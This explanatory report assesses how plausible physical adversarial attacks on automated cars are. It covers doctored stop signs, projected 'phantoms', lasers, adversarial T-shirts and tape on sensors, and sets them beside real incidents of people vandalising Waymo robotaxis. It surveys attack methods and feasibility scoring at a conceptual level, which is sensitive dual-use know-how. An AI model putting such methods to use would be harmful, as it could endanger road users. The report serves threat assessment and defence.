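# Physical adversarial attacks on vehicles: who could alter the road environment, and how plausible attacks on deployed cars are

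## What is a physical adversarial attack on a car, and what must a threat model specify?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to objects, surfaces or light in the world that makes a machine-learning system misread what its sensors record. In the best-known example, researchers put black and white stickers, shaped to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). A person still reads STOP, but an image classifier that the researchers had trained on American road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

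Researchers have since tried many other attacks that, like the stickers, don't involve touching the car. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists patterns on the road surface that imitate dirt, electronic displays that show false signs or pedestrians, and a round mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that a classifier identified it as 80 km/h.

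The 2017 classifier was not part of a car either. A phone on the car filmed the sign, and the classifier's output did not control steering or braking. Judging what such an error would do in traffic requires tracing how a car would use that output.

### From the camera image to the brakes

Most automated driving software works in stages. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences, lists the usual stages as perception (which includes detection and tracking), localization, prediction and planning, followed by vehicle control. Suppose a car with this kind of software approaches a stop sign.

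The camera delivers a stream of still frames. A detector, a neural network, searches each frame and proposes boxes around possible objects. Each box has a confidence that something is there and a probability for each class of object, and the software discards boxes that fall below set thresholds. The altered sign works by causing errors at this stage. The detector is harder to attack than the classifier of 2017. As *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) points out, a classifier only has to label a picture of one object, whereas a detector processes the whole scene, so an attacker has to influence both whether the system registers an object and how it classifies that object.

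A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates where each object is. If the detector misses the sign in a few frames, the tracker can keep its estimate. The timing of the misses matters as much as their number, because the car must register the sign while it still has room to brake. At 30 mph it needs roughly 15 metres, and in simulations reported in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the tracker had picked up the doctored signs before the car came that close. Some cars on sale to the public also store a detected sign until they have driven past its position. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) call this spatial memorization in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

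Tracking can also help an attack by turning a patchy false detection into a continuous false object, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The prediction stage then estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. If the false object appears to move, the software may predict that it will enter the car's path, even from a moderate distance, and the planner then brakes hard.

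Planning sets the path and speed. Many errors have no effect at this stage because the object doesn't affect the route or is still too far away. Other sensors may also contradict the camera. The last stage, control, converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three publicly available driving programs in a simulator by placing printed-style patterns in front of them. The patterns often corrupted the neural network's output. In some of the programs, however, the controller smoothed out the bad command, or a rule replaced the direction of the proposed path with that of the next GPS waypoint when the two differed too much.

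It therefore helps to distinguish detector-level success, which is the share of camera frames in which the perception model errs, from system-level success, which is an effect on the whole car, such as a missed stop, a lane departure or a wrong speed limit on the driver's display.

### Who is driving

A human driver can also catch an error. SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the car controls steering, speed or both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise are examples. At level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the system requests it. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, drives itself within defined areas and conditions with nobody at the wheel, and a level 5 car would do so everywhere. The distinction between driver assistance and driverless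 cars matters most for this report because in a driverless car a misread sign goes straight to the planner, with no supervising driver to catch the error.

In many cars on sale, camera-based sign recognition only displays a symbol on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues found the feature in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands.

### Altered roads, disturbed sensors and hacked computers

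Shen and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker intervenes. An attacker can change the environment by altering an object's colour, shape or position. They can also disturb a sensor directly, for instance by shining a laser into the camera, sending false satellite signals to the GPS receiver or sticking a translucent film with coloured spots on the lens. Or they can break into the software and plant malicious code. Here, only changes to the environment count as physical adversarial attacks. The distinction is sometimes fine, since light on a sign changes the road scene while light aimed into the lens interferes with the sensor. It matters because the attacks require different access. Putting a film on the lens requires touching the car, and planting malware requires a way into its computer, but an attacker can reach a road sign in public without any access to the car.

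Attacks on the environment differ in what they make the system do. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, distinguish a hiding attack, which makes the detector miss a real object, from an appearing attack, which makes it report an object that is not there. The 2017 stickers had elements of both, since they made the classifier report a speed limit sign instead of a stop sign.

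Spatial memorization, in which a car stores every detection, makes hiding a sign much harder than making a false one appear. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments and they were independent, which consecutive frames are not, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 35% of approaches. An appearing attack that works just 10% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 65%.

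### What the attacker knows about the model

Attackers usually use a computer to find an effective pattern. They start from a picture of the object, measure how small changes affect the model's output, and keep adjusting the picture until it causes the error they want across many distances and angles. In a white-box attack, they know the model's internal parameters and can calculate directly which changes will help. Attacks made without the parameters are called black-box. Researchers use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

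A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to submit many inputs and observe the outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST. This suits attacks on an online service, but with a car the attacker would have to hold up one print after another and watch the dashboard. The second is to design the pattern on a surrogate model, a publicly available model that stands in for the closed system, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

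Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box assumption partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues, who tested commercial cars seven years later, wrote that there was no generally effective way to do this, and they treated transferring attacks from surrogate models as the most realistic case. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review assumed white-box knowledge, and 9.3% were black-box.

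### The elements of a threat model

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can touch and what limits them. Nobody can judge an attack on a car without all five. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem.

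A threat model should state the attacker's **goal** as an event on the road, because a wrong label alone gains the attacker nothing. Shen and colleagues find three kinds of goal in the literature: a safety hazard such as a collision, a traffic violation, and an obstruction that leaves the car stuck. The goal also determines how precise the error has to be, since any wrong label can make a car miss a stop, but only a particular one will make it speed up.

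**Knowledge** covers what the attacker knows about the model and about the car's make, software version and route. This part of the threat model also specifies whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit first. An attacker who puts a sticker on a pole has to do this, because the sticker stays the same while the manufacturer photographs it and retrains the model.

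Wong and colleagues limit their attacker's **access** to fixing one pattern to a surface in a public place. The attacker cannot change the pattern later or influence GPS or other sensors. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) restricts the attacker to bus shelter panels and billboards. The attacker can put up weather-resistant prints or take over a digital display, perhaps with an insider's help.

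Gilmer and colleagues set out a scale for how much **concealment** an attack needs. At the strict end, people must be unable to tell the altered object from the original. Further along, the object only has to look unsuspicious, like the graffiti stickers, and at the far end its appearance doesn't matter. Wong and colleagues place their attacker at the far end because no human supervises the cars they study. That is reasonable for the inside of a driverless car, but it leaves out pedestrians, other drivers and road crews, any of whom may report a strange sign.

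Finally, a threat model must specify the **harm** that counts as success, which could be a frame with a wrong label, a car that brakes for no reason, or a collision. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns that success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives.

Two invented attackers show how far the answers can diverge.

| Element | Prankster at one junction | Someone targeting one particular car |
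|---|---|---|
| Goal | Some passing car brakes or misses a stop | This car stops or leaves its lane at a chosen time |
| Knowledge | Little; many makes pass, all with closed software | Make and model, perhaps software version and usual route |
| Access | One sign or stretch of road, for a few minutes | Places on the route, or a vehicle driving ahead |
| Concealment | Has to last until a susceptible car comes by | Has to last for one encounter |
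| Success | One visible reaction | The planned effect on the chosen car |

The prankster needs only a very low success rate. If 500 cars with automated features pass in a day and the pattern affects 1% of them, five react. But the pattern has to transfer to at least one of several unknown models, work in daylight and rain, and affect a car before a road crew removes it.

The second attacker gets few chances and needs a specific result, but can prepare, for example by renting the same model of car and rehearsing. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an elaborate version in which the attacker drives in front of the victim with a large screen on the back of the vehicle, observes the victim's reactions with cameras or laser sensors, and changes the displayed pattern accordingly. This overcomes a fixed sticker's inability to adapt, but the attacker must stay at the scene, in a conspicuous vehicle,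 for as long as the attack lasts.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

Papers and news reports often call these attacks realistic, which can mean that someone could build them, that they would work on the road, that someone would choose to use them, or that they would cause harm.

The 2017 stickers showed that someone can build a physical adversarial attack. Eykholt and colleagues also argued that high success rates in laboratory and drive-by tests made the attack likely to work in the conditions cars commonly meet. Other researchers then found that the same signs did not fool two standard detectors. Shepherd reviewed the exchange in *Three Paper Thursday*, on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, and accepted that physical attacks were possible but wanted more credible evidence before calling them an imminent threat. That is a sound reading, because fooling one's own classifier does not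 show what a closed commercial system would do at speed.

An attacker's choice of method depends on their motive and the alternatives available. Vassilev and colleagues mention cars that swerved into oncoming lanes and misread stop signs among the well-known cases in their introduction, but their section on real-world evasion attacks covers only face recognition, phishing pages and malware. The phishing attackers got past a commercial detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any of the optimization common in the research literature.

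Successful attacks vary in how much harm they cause. A wrong speed limit on a dashboard may only briefly confuse the driver. Missing a stop sign may cause no harm on an empty road but could kill someone at a busy crossing.

Automotive security engineers already separate some of these questions. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard, they rate an attack's impact and feasibility separately, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains. One common way to rate feasibility is to add up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires, without scoring motive. Where several methods lead to the same result, the standard suggests, as an example, using the rating of the most feasible one. A computed sticker would therefore raise the feasibility rating for a missed stop sign only if it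 were easier than every cruder way of removing or hiding the sign.

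## Who might interfere with cars, and what have people done so far?

A feasibility rating doesn't cover whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. The best evidence of that is what people have already done to automated cars and road signs. Much of this evidence comes from American cities where Waymo runs robotaxis, which are easy to recognise and have no driver to confront someone interfering with them.

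### Protesters and people with a grudge

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing how a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. The group was campaigning against the expansion of the robotaxi operators Waymo and Cruise, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, *San Francisco's race for robotaxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*, describes one of these actions, in which masked people surround a car on a dark street and one of them puts a cone on it. The hazard lights come on and the car stops. An organiser told NPR, in a story carried by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, that the group thought a coned car was "a funny image that could captivate people".

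An adversarial sticker would have served these protesters less well than a cone. Anyone watching the video can see that a cone has stopped the car, whereas a car that brakes at a doctored sign just looks faulty. Activists who want to show that the cars are faulty also don't need to cause the faults themselves. Safe Street Rebel had already catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders by the two companies' cars.

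Police in Denver believe one man has egged Waymos at least 30 times since the company launched its service there in September 2026, as Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. He pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a robotaxi, puts cones around it and throws eggs, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). Nobody knows his motive, but the Corolla is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers at Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had done no damage, but it is still collecting evidence.

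The Denver cones work because the car detects them correctly and its software treats cones as the edge of a closed area. The man exploits this sensible rule, and anyone with a cone could do the same. This isn't a physical adversarial attack, since the perception system makes no mistake.

Other people have physically damaged the cars. During Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, which set it alight (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown*, 2024). Later that year, prosecutors charged one person with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos. In June 2025, at least five cars, believed to be Waymos, burned near Union Station in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and Waymo suspended its downtown service (Fox 11 Los Angeles,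 *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue*, 2025). That August, the San Francisco District Attorney charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymos. In July 2026, police arrested a man who had stood on a Waymo at a busy junction and pulled pieces off its lidar, the laser sensor on the roof (Los Angeles Times, *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*, 2026).

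A patient attacker with a grudge might prefer misleading a car's perception to arson, because the company takes the blame for the error if the trick stays hidden. But fire and slashed tyres do immediate, certain damage, and the people who used them don't seem to have minded that the damage looked deliberate.

### Pranksters and the Florida stop sign

Pranksters interfered with road signs long before robotaxis existed. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds in Hillsborough County, Florida, drove into a junction where the stop sign was lying out of sight at the side of the road. They didn't stop, and a lorry with right of way hit their car and killed all three.

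Police charged three young people who admitted to stealing signs in the area. One said they had taken 19 signs "for a rush", The Spokesman-Review reported. In May 1997 a jury convicted all three of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years in prison. He told one of them that he didn't believe they had meant to kill anyone.

An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in March 2001 because of improper remarks in the prosecution's closing argument, and the state dismissed the charges two months later. The defendants had always denied touching that particular sign, and the National Registry of Exonerations gives several reasons to doubt the prosecution's case. A friend who had testified that the thefts took place the night before the crash later said he had lied about the date. Other witnesses had seen the sign down days earlier. One man had watched a lorry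 reverse towards the sign the day before the crash, and when he came back after lunch it was on the ground. The courts never established how the sign came down.

A prankster wants a thrill, a trophy or a visible reaction. Stealing a road sign provides the first two straight away. A computed pattern takes preparation, and cars may not react to it. Pranksters would have more reason to use one if somebody published a printable pattern that reliably worked on a popular model, because copying it would take no skill. The cone trick was similarly easy to copy.

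### Robbers, kidnappers and fraudsters

A robber who wants to stop a particular driverless car and keep it there only has to stand in front of it, because the software keeps the car still while a person is close by.

*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith) describes several attacks on Waymo cars. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched a car's windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told the passengers that they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger open up. They gave up after about five minutes. In May 2026 a San Francisco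 passenger spent roughly ten minutes in a stationary Waymo while two vandals shattered the windscreen in front of him, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

In each case the car had detected the people around it and was behaving as designed. A false stop sign would work less well for a robber, because a car that stops at a sign soon drives on. It also wouldn't reduce the risk of being seen, since the robber would still have to be there to rob anyone.

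A kidnapper might want to send the car somewhere else, which is harder to do by standing in the road. Misleading the car could help, and researchers have hijacked a car's route in simulation. On a real street, the kidnapper would also have to deal with the passenger and the operator. Waymo can intervene remotely. In September 2026 it pulled over a car in San Francisco and alerted the emergency services after detecting a firearm on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). Someone who wants the car itself might try to drive it away instead of misleading it. The same article mentions a man whom police took into custody in 2025 after he allegedly got behind the wheel of a Waymo and tried to do this.

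Insurance fraudsters need a minor collision that looks like someone else's fault, which they can cause by braking hard in front of another driver. Making the car ahead brake for a false object and then hitting it would work less well, because insurers tend to blame the driver behind. Hiding an obstacle from the victim's car might cause a suitable collision, but the fraudster would have little control over the speed of impact. Robotaxis are especially unattractive targets for a staged crash because they carry so many cameras. Waymo's latest Jaguars have 29, which film in every direction, as Jacobs notes in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*.

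### Extortionists, terrorists and states

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have suggested more serious motives. They tricked a Tesla and a Mobileye driver-assistance device with "phantoms", which are brief images of signs or obstacles from a projector or screen. The team speculated that someone might use phantoms for extortion, terrorism or mischief, according to *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, from Americans for Ben-Gurion University.

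Extortion is the most plausible of the three as a use for this technique. A slashed tyre disables one car, but an image that fools one car may fool every car with the same software, which would give the extortionist leverage over the whole company. However, the company will want proof, and each demonstration gives its engineers recordings they can use to retrain the model.

Terrorists generally want deaths and attention, and someone willing to kill with a vehicle can drive it themselves. A doctored sign offers only a chance of a crash at some unknown time, and the public may mistake the crash for an accident.

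An intelligence service, unlike a terrorist, might want a death to look like an accident, and it would have the resources for the rehearsals needed to attack a particular car. But this is conjecture, and such a service would have other ways to harm someone, many of which don't depend on a neural network making a specific mistake at a specific moment. If the aim were to disrupt a whole fleet, breaking into the operator's computers would affect far more cars than placing a picture at one junction.

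### Does the risk of exposure deter attackers?

Ben Nassi, then a doctoral student on the Ben-Gurion team, said that earlier attacks, unlike phantoms, "leave forensic evidence and require complicated preparation". *MobilBye* (2019), a paper on projecting false signs, argues that altering real signs is impractical because the attacker must understand the target system deeply and be near the sign. Together, these points imply that the need to expose themselves for an uncertain gain has deterred attackers, and that a method that lets them work from a distance would make attacks more attractive.

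Several proposed attacks let the attacker stay away from the scene. *MobilBye* uses a drone. The Ben-Gurion team also imagined an attacker who hacks a roadside billboard and inserts a few altered frames into its video. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), the attacker breaks into a computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. Somebody else then unknowingly puts the advertisement up beside the road.

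The first half of the argument, that exposure deters people, fits the record poorly. People have burned, climbed on and slashed robotaxis in front of the cars' own cameras, despite a real risk of being caught. KQED reported that, according to the district attorney, those cameras caught the suspect in the 17 tyre slashings, who pleaded not guilty. Police identified a 14-year-old as the suspect in the Chinatown arson, and prosecutors filed charges (Local News Matters, 2024).

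The risk of exposure didn't deter these people, but it may have deterred more calculating attackers. Yet altering a sign is less exposed than most of what robotaxi vandals do, because the attacker can do it at night and leave before the target arrives. In 1997 an engineer for Hillsborough County estimated that a quarter of all the road signs ever put up in the Tampa area had been stolen, vandalised or knocked down, the Los Angeles Times reported. Even if accidents account for many of them, a lot of people evidently interfere with signs and get away with it. So fear of exposure can't be the main reason why someone would avoid putting an adversarial sticker on a sign. A better explanation is that they would gain nothing from it that they couldn't get with a cone or a spanner.

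The second half of the argument is stronger, but it has limits. An attacker who hacks a billboard doesn't have to be at the roadside, but the computer intrusion is itself a crime and can leave traces. Anyone can photograph the tampered advertisement while it is on display, and the attacker can't easily choose which car will pass it or when. A drone with a projector has to hover near the road, where people can see it, and its pilot has to recover it afterwards.

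A phantom also leaves some evidence, because an image that fools the car must have appeared in its camera. That evidence is in the car rather than at the roadside, and it is useful only if the car saves the footage and someone looks at it in time. Neither is guaranteed. After a burglar used a Waymo as a getaway car in January 2026, San Francisco police waited until April to file a warrant. By then the company no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage. Jacobs reports that police had made no arrest nearly six months after the burglary.

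So remote methods mainly help attackers who are already skilled and patient, such as extortionists or states. They offer little to a protester who wants people to watch.

### What would an absence of known attacks prove?

The people in the incidents above used cones, eggs, fire, blades and their own bodies, and none used a pattern designed to fool a neural network. But these incidents reached the news because they were conspicuous, so news reports are a poor source for finding cases where a car misread a sign.

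A driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard for a few seconds will probably ignore it and forget it. A robotaxi might stop for no obvious reason, but robotaxis have also behaved strangely without being attacked. Barmann's list for Waymo includes cars that drove into flooded streets in San Antonio, froze at junctions when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, and blocked traffic there on 4 July 2026. An engineer reviewing an odd stop would therefore have good reason to suspect the software first. A road crew that found a sticker like those of 2017 might well take it for graffiti.

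Even a crude change to a sign can go unreported. At least 11 people who testified at the Florida trial had noticed the fallen stop sign in the 24 hours before the crash, and none had reported it. One witness said they "just went back to work, got busy". The crash killed three people and led to a police investigation and years of litigation, but it still isn't clear whether a thief or a lorry brought the sign down. Investigators would find it even harder to recognise an attack that left the sign standing and legible.

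Attacks could have happened even if none are on the public record. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack has a 5% chance of being recognised and made public, independently of the others. The chance that the public would know of none is then about 36% after 20 attacks (0.95^20) and about 0.6% after 100. On these assumptions, an empty record would be plausible after a couple of dozen attacks but very unlikely after hundreds.

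The number depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If investigators never check signs after unexplained braking, they will miss every attack for the same reason, and the number could be much larger. But once they recognise one attack, they may go back to old recordings and find more.

The severity of an attack also affects how likely it is to come to light. If a pattern repeatedly made one company's cars crash at the same junction, the company would have recordings and a strong incentive to find the cause, so a lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that this hadn't happened. It would be much weaker evidence about a single attempt on one privately owned car. It would be almost no evidence about failed attempts, because a pattern that doesn't work leaves behind only a marked sign, and many signs are already marked.

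## What access, skill and equipment does each attack need?

The people who have interfered with automated cars so far have mostly used whatever was available. A physical adversarial attack takes more preparation, which depends on the method. Printing a pattern costs almost nothing, but the attacker has to find one that fools a model they can't inspect. Projecting a picture of an ordinary speed limit sign takes little knowledge of the model, but someone has to bring a projector and keep it running while the car passes.

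*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rated published attacks on cameras and found a similar trade-off. Most attacks with stickers, prints and solid objects scored badly on feasibility, largely because they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Several attacks with projectors and lasers scored well because they assumed no such knowledge, although some needed specialised equipment or an expert.

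The table compares eight methods. The times and the exposure are rough estimates based on what each method involves.

| Method | Place of access | Time on site | Equipment | Knowledge of the target model | Exposure to witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | The sign | Minutes | Ordinary printer | High; a surrogate if the model is closed | Brief, but the stickers stay on view |
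| Whole-sign poster | The sign, or a wall or pole nearby | Minutes | Large-format printer | High; a surrogate if the model is closed | Brief, but the poster stays on view |
| Patch on the road | The traffic lane | Minutes, in the path of traffic | Large, hard-wearing print | High; a surrogate if the model is closed | High while laying it |
| Billboard | Advertising space, rented or hacked | Possibly none | A booking or a computer intrusion | High; a surrogate if the model is closed | Low at the roadside, but leaves records |
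| Projector | Within range of a road, wall or sign | As long as the attack lasts | Projector and power, perhaps a drone | Little for a plain image of a sign | Moderate; the light may draw attention |
| Light or laser | In line of sight of the sign or signal | As long as the attack lasts | From a simple laser to specialised optics | Often none | Low to moderate |
| Screen on another vehicle | The road ahead of the target | As long as the attack lasts | Vehicle, large screen, sensors | A surrogate, plus the target's visible reactions | High |
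| Patterned clothing | Pavement or crossing | As long as the attack lasts | Printed shirts | A surrogate | The wearer is in full view, but may look ordinary |

A poster gives the attacker more choice of place than stickers do, because it could go on private land and doesn't require touching a road sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and invented signs so that their classifier read them as traffic signs. In drive-by tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the model, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The team also used lenticular printing, the ridged plastic found on postcards whose picture changes when they are tilted, which can show one sign to the driver and another to a camera mounted at a different angle. For this, the attacker needs to know where the camera is, but nothing about the neural network.

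Road patches require the riskiest access, because the attacker has to work in the lane. Once in place, though, they can be hard to notice. For example, Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a poster that blends into the road surface and makes camera-based detectors report an obstacle where there is none.

Laser attacks would be harder to carry out beside a road than one published rating suggests. Kühr and colleagues rated a laser attack as feasible with standard equipment and little expertise. But *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time. The rating missed this difficulty because it measured the attacker's opportunity by distance alone.

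### Patterned clothing

A pedestrian can wear an adversarial pattern anywhere they can walk. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a small test of a hiding attack. A pedestrian stood still with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest, facing a car that approached at about 7 km/h, little more than walking pace. A phone in the car filmed them. The detector recognised the person with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank and missed them completely when it carried the pattern. The test covered only the detector, and no automated system was driving the car.

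Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested an appearing attack entirely in a simulator and measured whether the car stopped. They used a surrogate model to hide a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, then put the picture on the T-shirts of pedestrians at a junction from which they had removed the real stop sign. Only one of the 27 driving programs available to them reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none, so they attacked that one.

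A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never made the car stop in ten runs. The team found that a T-shirt was too small, since the same pattern worked at the size of a real sign, so they split the picture between two people. Two people standing still had no effect. When the pair walked along with the slow-moving car, keeping the two halves in view and lined up from its camera, the car falsely detected a stop sign and stopped in five of ten runs.

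The control runs make it doubtful that the computed pattern was responsible. Two walkers wearing the plain camellia stopped the car in three runs out of ten, compared with five for the doctored one, and two in unmarked shirts stopped it in one. With so few runs, chance could easily produce the gap between five and three (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.65). The driving program also reported more stop signs per pedestrian with the plain camellia than with the doctored one. Even with nobody at the junction, it reported about six stop-sign detections per run.

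Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues say that someone with no expertise could print a red flower on a shirt and get a similar result. If so, the attack takes less skill than computing a pattern would. But two people must keep pace with a slow car in full view of it, and they could stop the same car by stepping into the road.

### Tape on the car's own sensors

An attacker can also put the pattern on the sensor itself. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers in Munich place a specific tape over a car's camera or lidar. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers an attacker who sticks something on the camera while the car is parked. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies damage to the lens.

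Attacks that put tape on a car's camera are boundary cases, because they don't alter the road. Tape costs as little as a sticker on a sign, but the attacker has to touch the car. They need only a moment in a car park, and they can choose which car to affect. The tape then travels with the car and stays in the same part of every image, whereas a sign changes size and position in the image as the car approaches. The attack would suit someone targeting one person, but it would suit a prankster or an extortionist less well, because each piece of tape affects only one car and anyone who cleans or inspects the camera may find it.

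### Why knowledge of the model is the hardest requirement

Anyone can reach a road sign and buy a printer, but the parameters of a commercial perception model are inside the car's computer, and manufacturers rarely publish them. Without them, the attacker has to work by trial and error, and when a print fails, the car's dashboard doesn't show whether it nearly worked or which part to change.

The attacker also needs to know what happens to the image before it reaches the neural network. Kühr and colleagues explain that the sensor and an image processor adjust colour, contrast, noise and size, in ways that vary between manufacturers. Some car cameras replace some of the colour-sensitive pixels with clear ones, so they record colour differently from a phone. A pattern that depends on exact colours may therefore produce quite different input for the car's model than for the attacker's.

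Threat models in research papers often assume that the attacker can get the technical information an attack needs. *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch that takes effect when the attacker directs sound at the car's motion sensors. The paper assumes the attacker knows the architecture and parameters of algorithms similar to the car's, and can buy the same model of camera and measure its properties.

Eykholt and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues both thought an attacker could copy the car's model. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested training a classifier on the model's outputs for many images. But the quality of the copy depends on the outputs the attacker can collect, and a production car exposes few of them.

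The remaining option is to transfer an attack from a surrogate network. Networks trained on similar pictures for the same task often rely on similar features, so a pattern that fools one may fool another. With white-box access to a surrogate, the attacker can compute a promising pattern at home without any contact with the target. But they can't determine from the surrogate whether the pattern will work on the real car, whether it will cause the intended error, or how tracking and spatial memorization will affect the result. A software update may also make a previously successful pattern stop working.

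The choice of surrogate model can make an attack look stronger than it is. Researchers have often tested sign attacks on two small classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found both significantly easier to fool than general-purpose networks. Success on either is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work on a commercial system.

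### How much skill it takes to repeat a published attack

A published attack can be hard to repeat, even with full knowledge of the model. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed the cybersecurity risk of an altered traffic sign. They had expertise in both AI and security. They chose GRAPHITE, a method for computing patches that came with public code, and used it on a German road sign classifier whose parameters they had.

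Researchers trying to reproduce a published patch attack found that the paper and code left out details they needed. Some settings appeared only in the code, which also had faults they had to fix, so they wrote their own version. Its patches fooled the classifier in 75.37% of simulated views, against 77.53% for the published code. With a different set of simulated distortions, the figure dropped to 54.97%.

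They then simulated the errors that arise when someone prints a patch, sticks it on and films it. Without these errors, the patches succeeded in 70% of cases. A change of perspective alone cut that to 23%, and the worst combination of rotation, colour, brightness and perspective changes cut it to 7%.

Finally, they printed patches on office paper and attached them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. The patches worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but a small change in the camera's angle could make them fail. Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that they had not found a reliable way to produce robust patches, and that doing so on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge.

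This was one method, tried by people with limited time, and better-documented code would have saved them much of the work. But they had the target's parameters and a stationary indoor sign, neither of which an attacker would have against a commercial car.

### How engineers turn effort into a score

Hamon and Junklewitz didn't score the attack under ISO/SAE 21434. The standard leaves the choice of scoring method open, but its Annex G gives three examples, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* lists. One is based only on whether the attacker comes in over a network, from nearby, locally or by physical contact. Another uses measures from CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws. The third adds up points for five kinds of effort. It suits altered signs best because it includes the work of designing the pattern.

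*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult or none 10 |
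| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. Totals up to 13 are rated High for feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low.

Kühr and colleagues applied this method to the 2017 stop-sign stickers. They gave 11 points for white-box knowledge, 8 for needing multiple experts, 1 for the window of opportunity, which they measured as a distance of under 10 metres, and none for equipment. The total is 20, which the method rates as Low. They left out elapsed time because they thought it was a poor fit for attacks on camera hardware.

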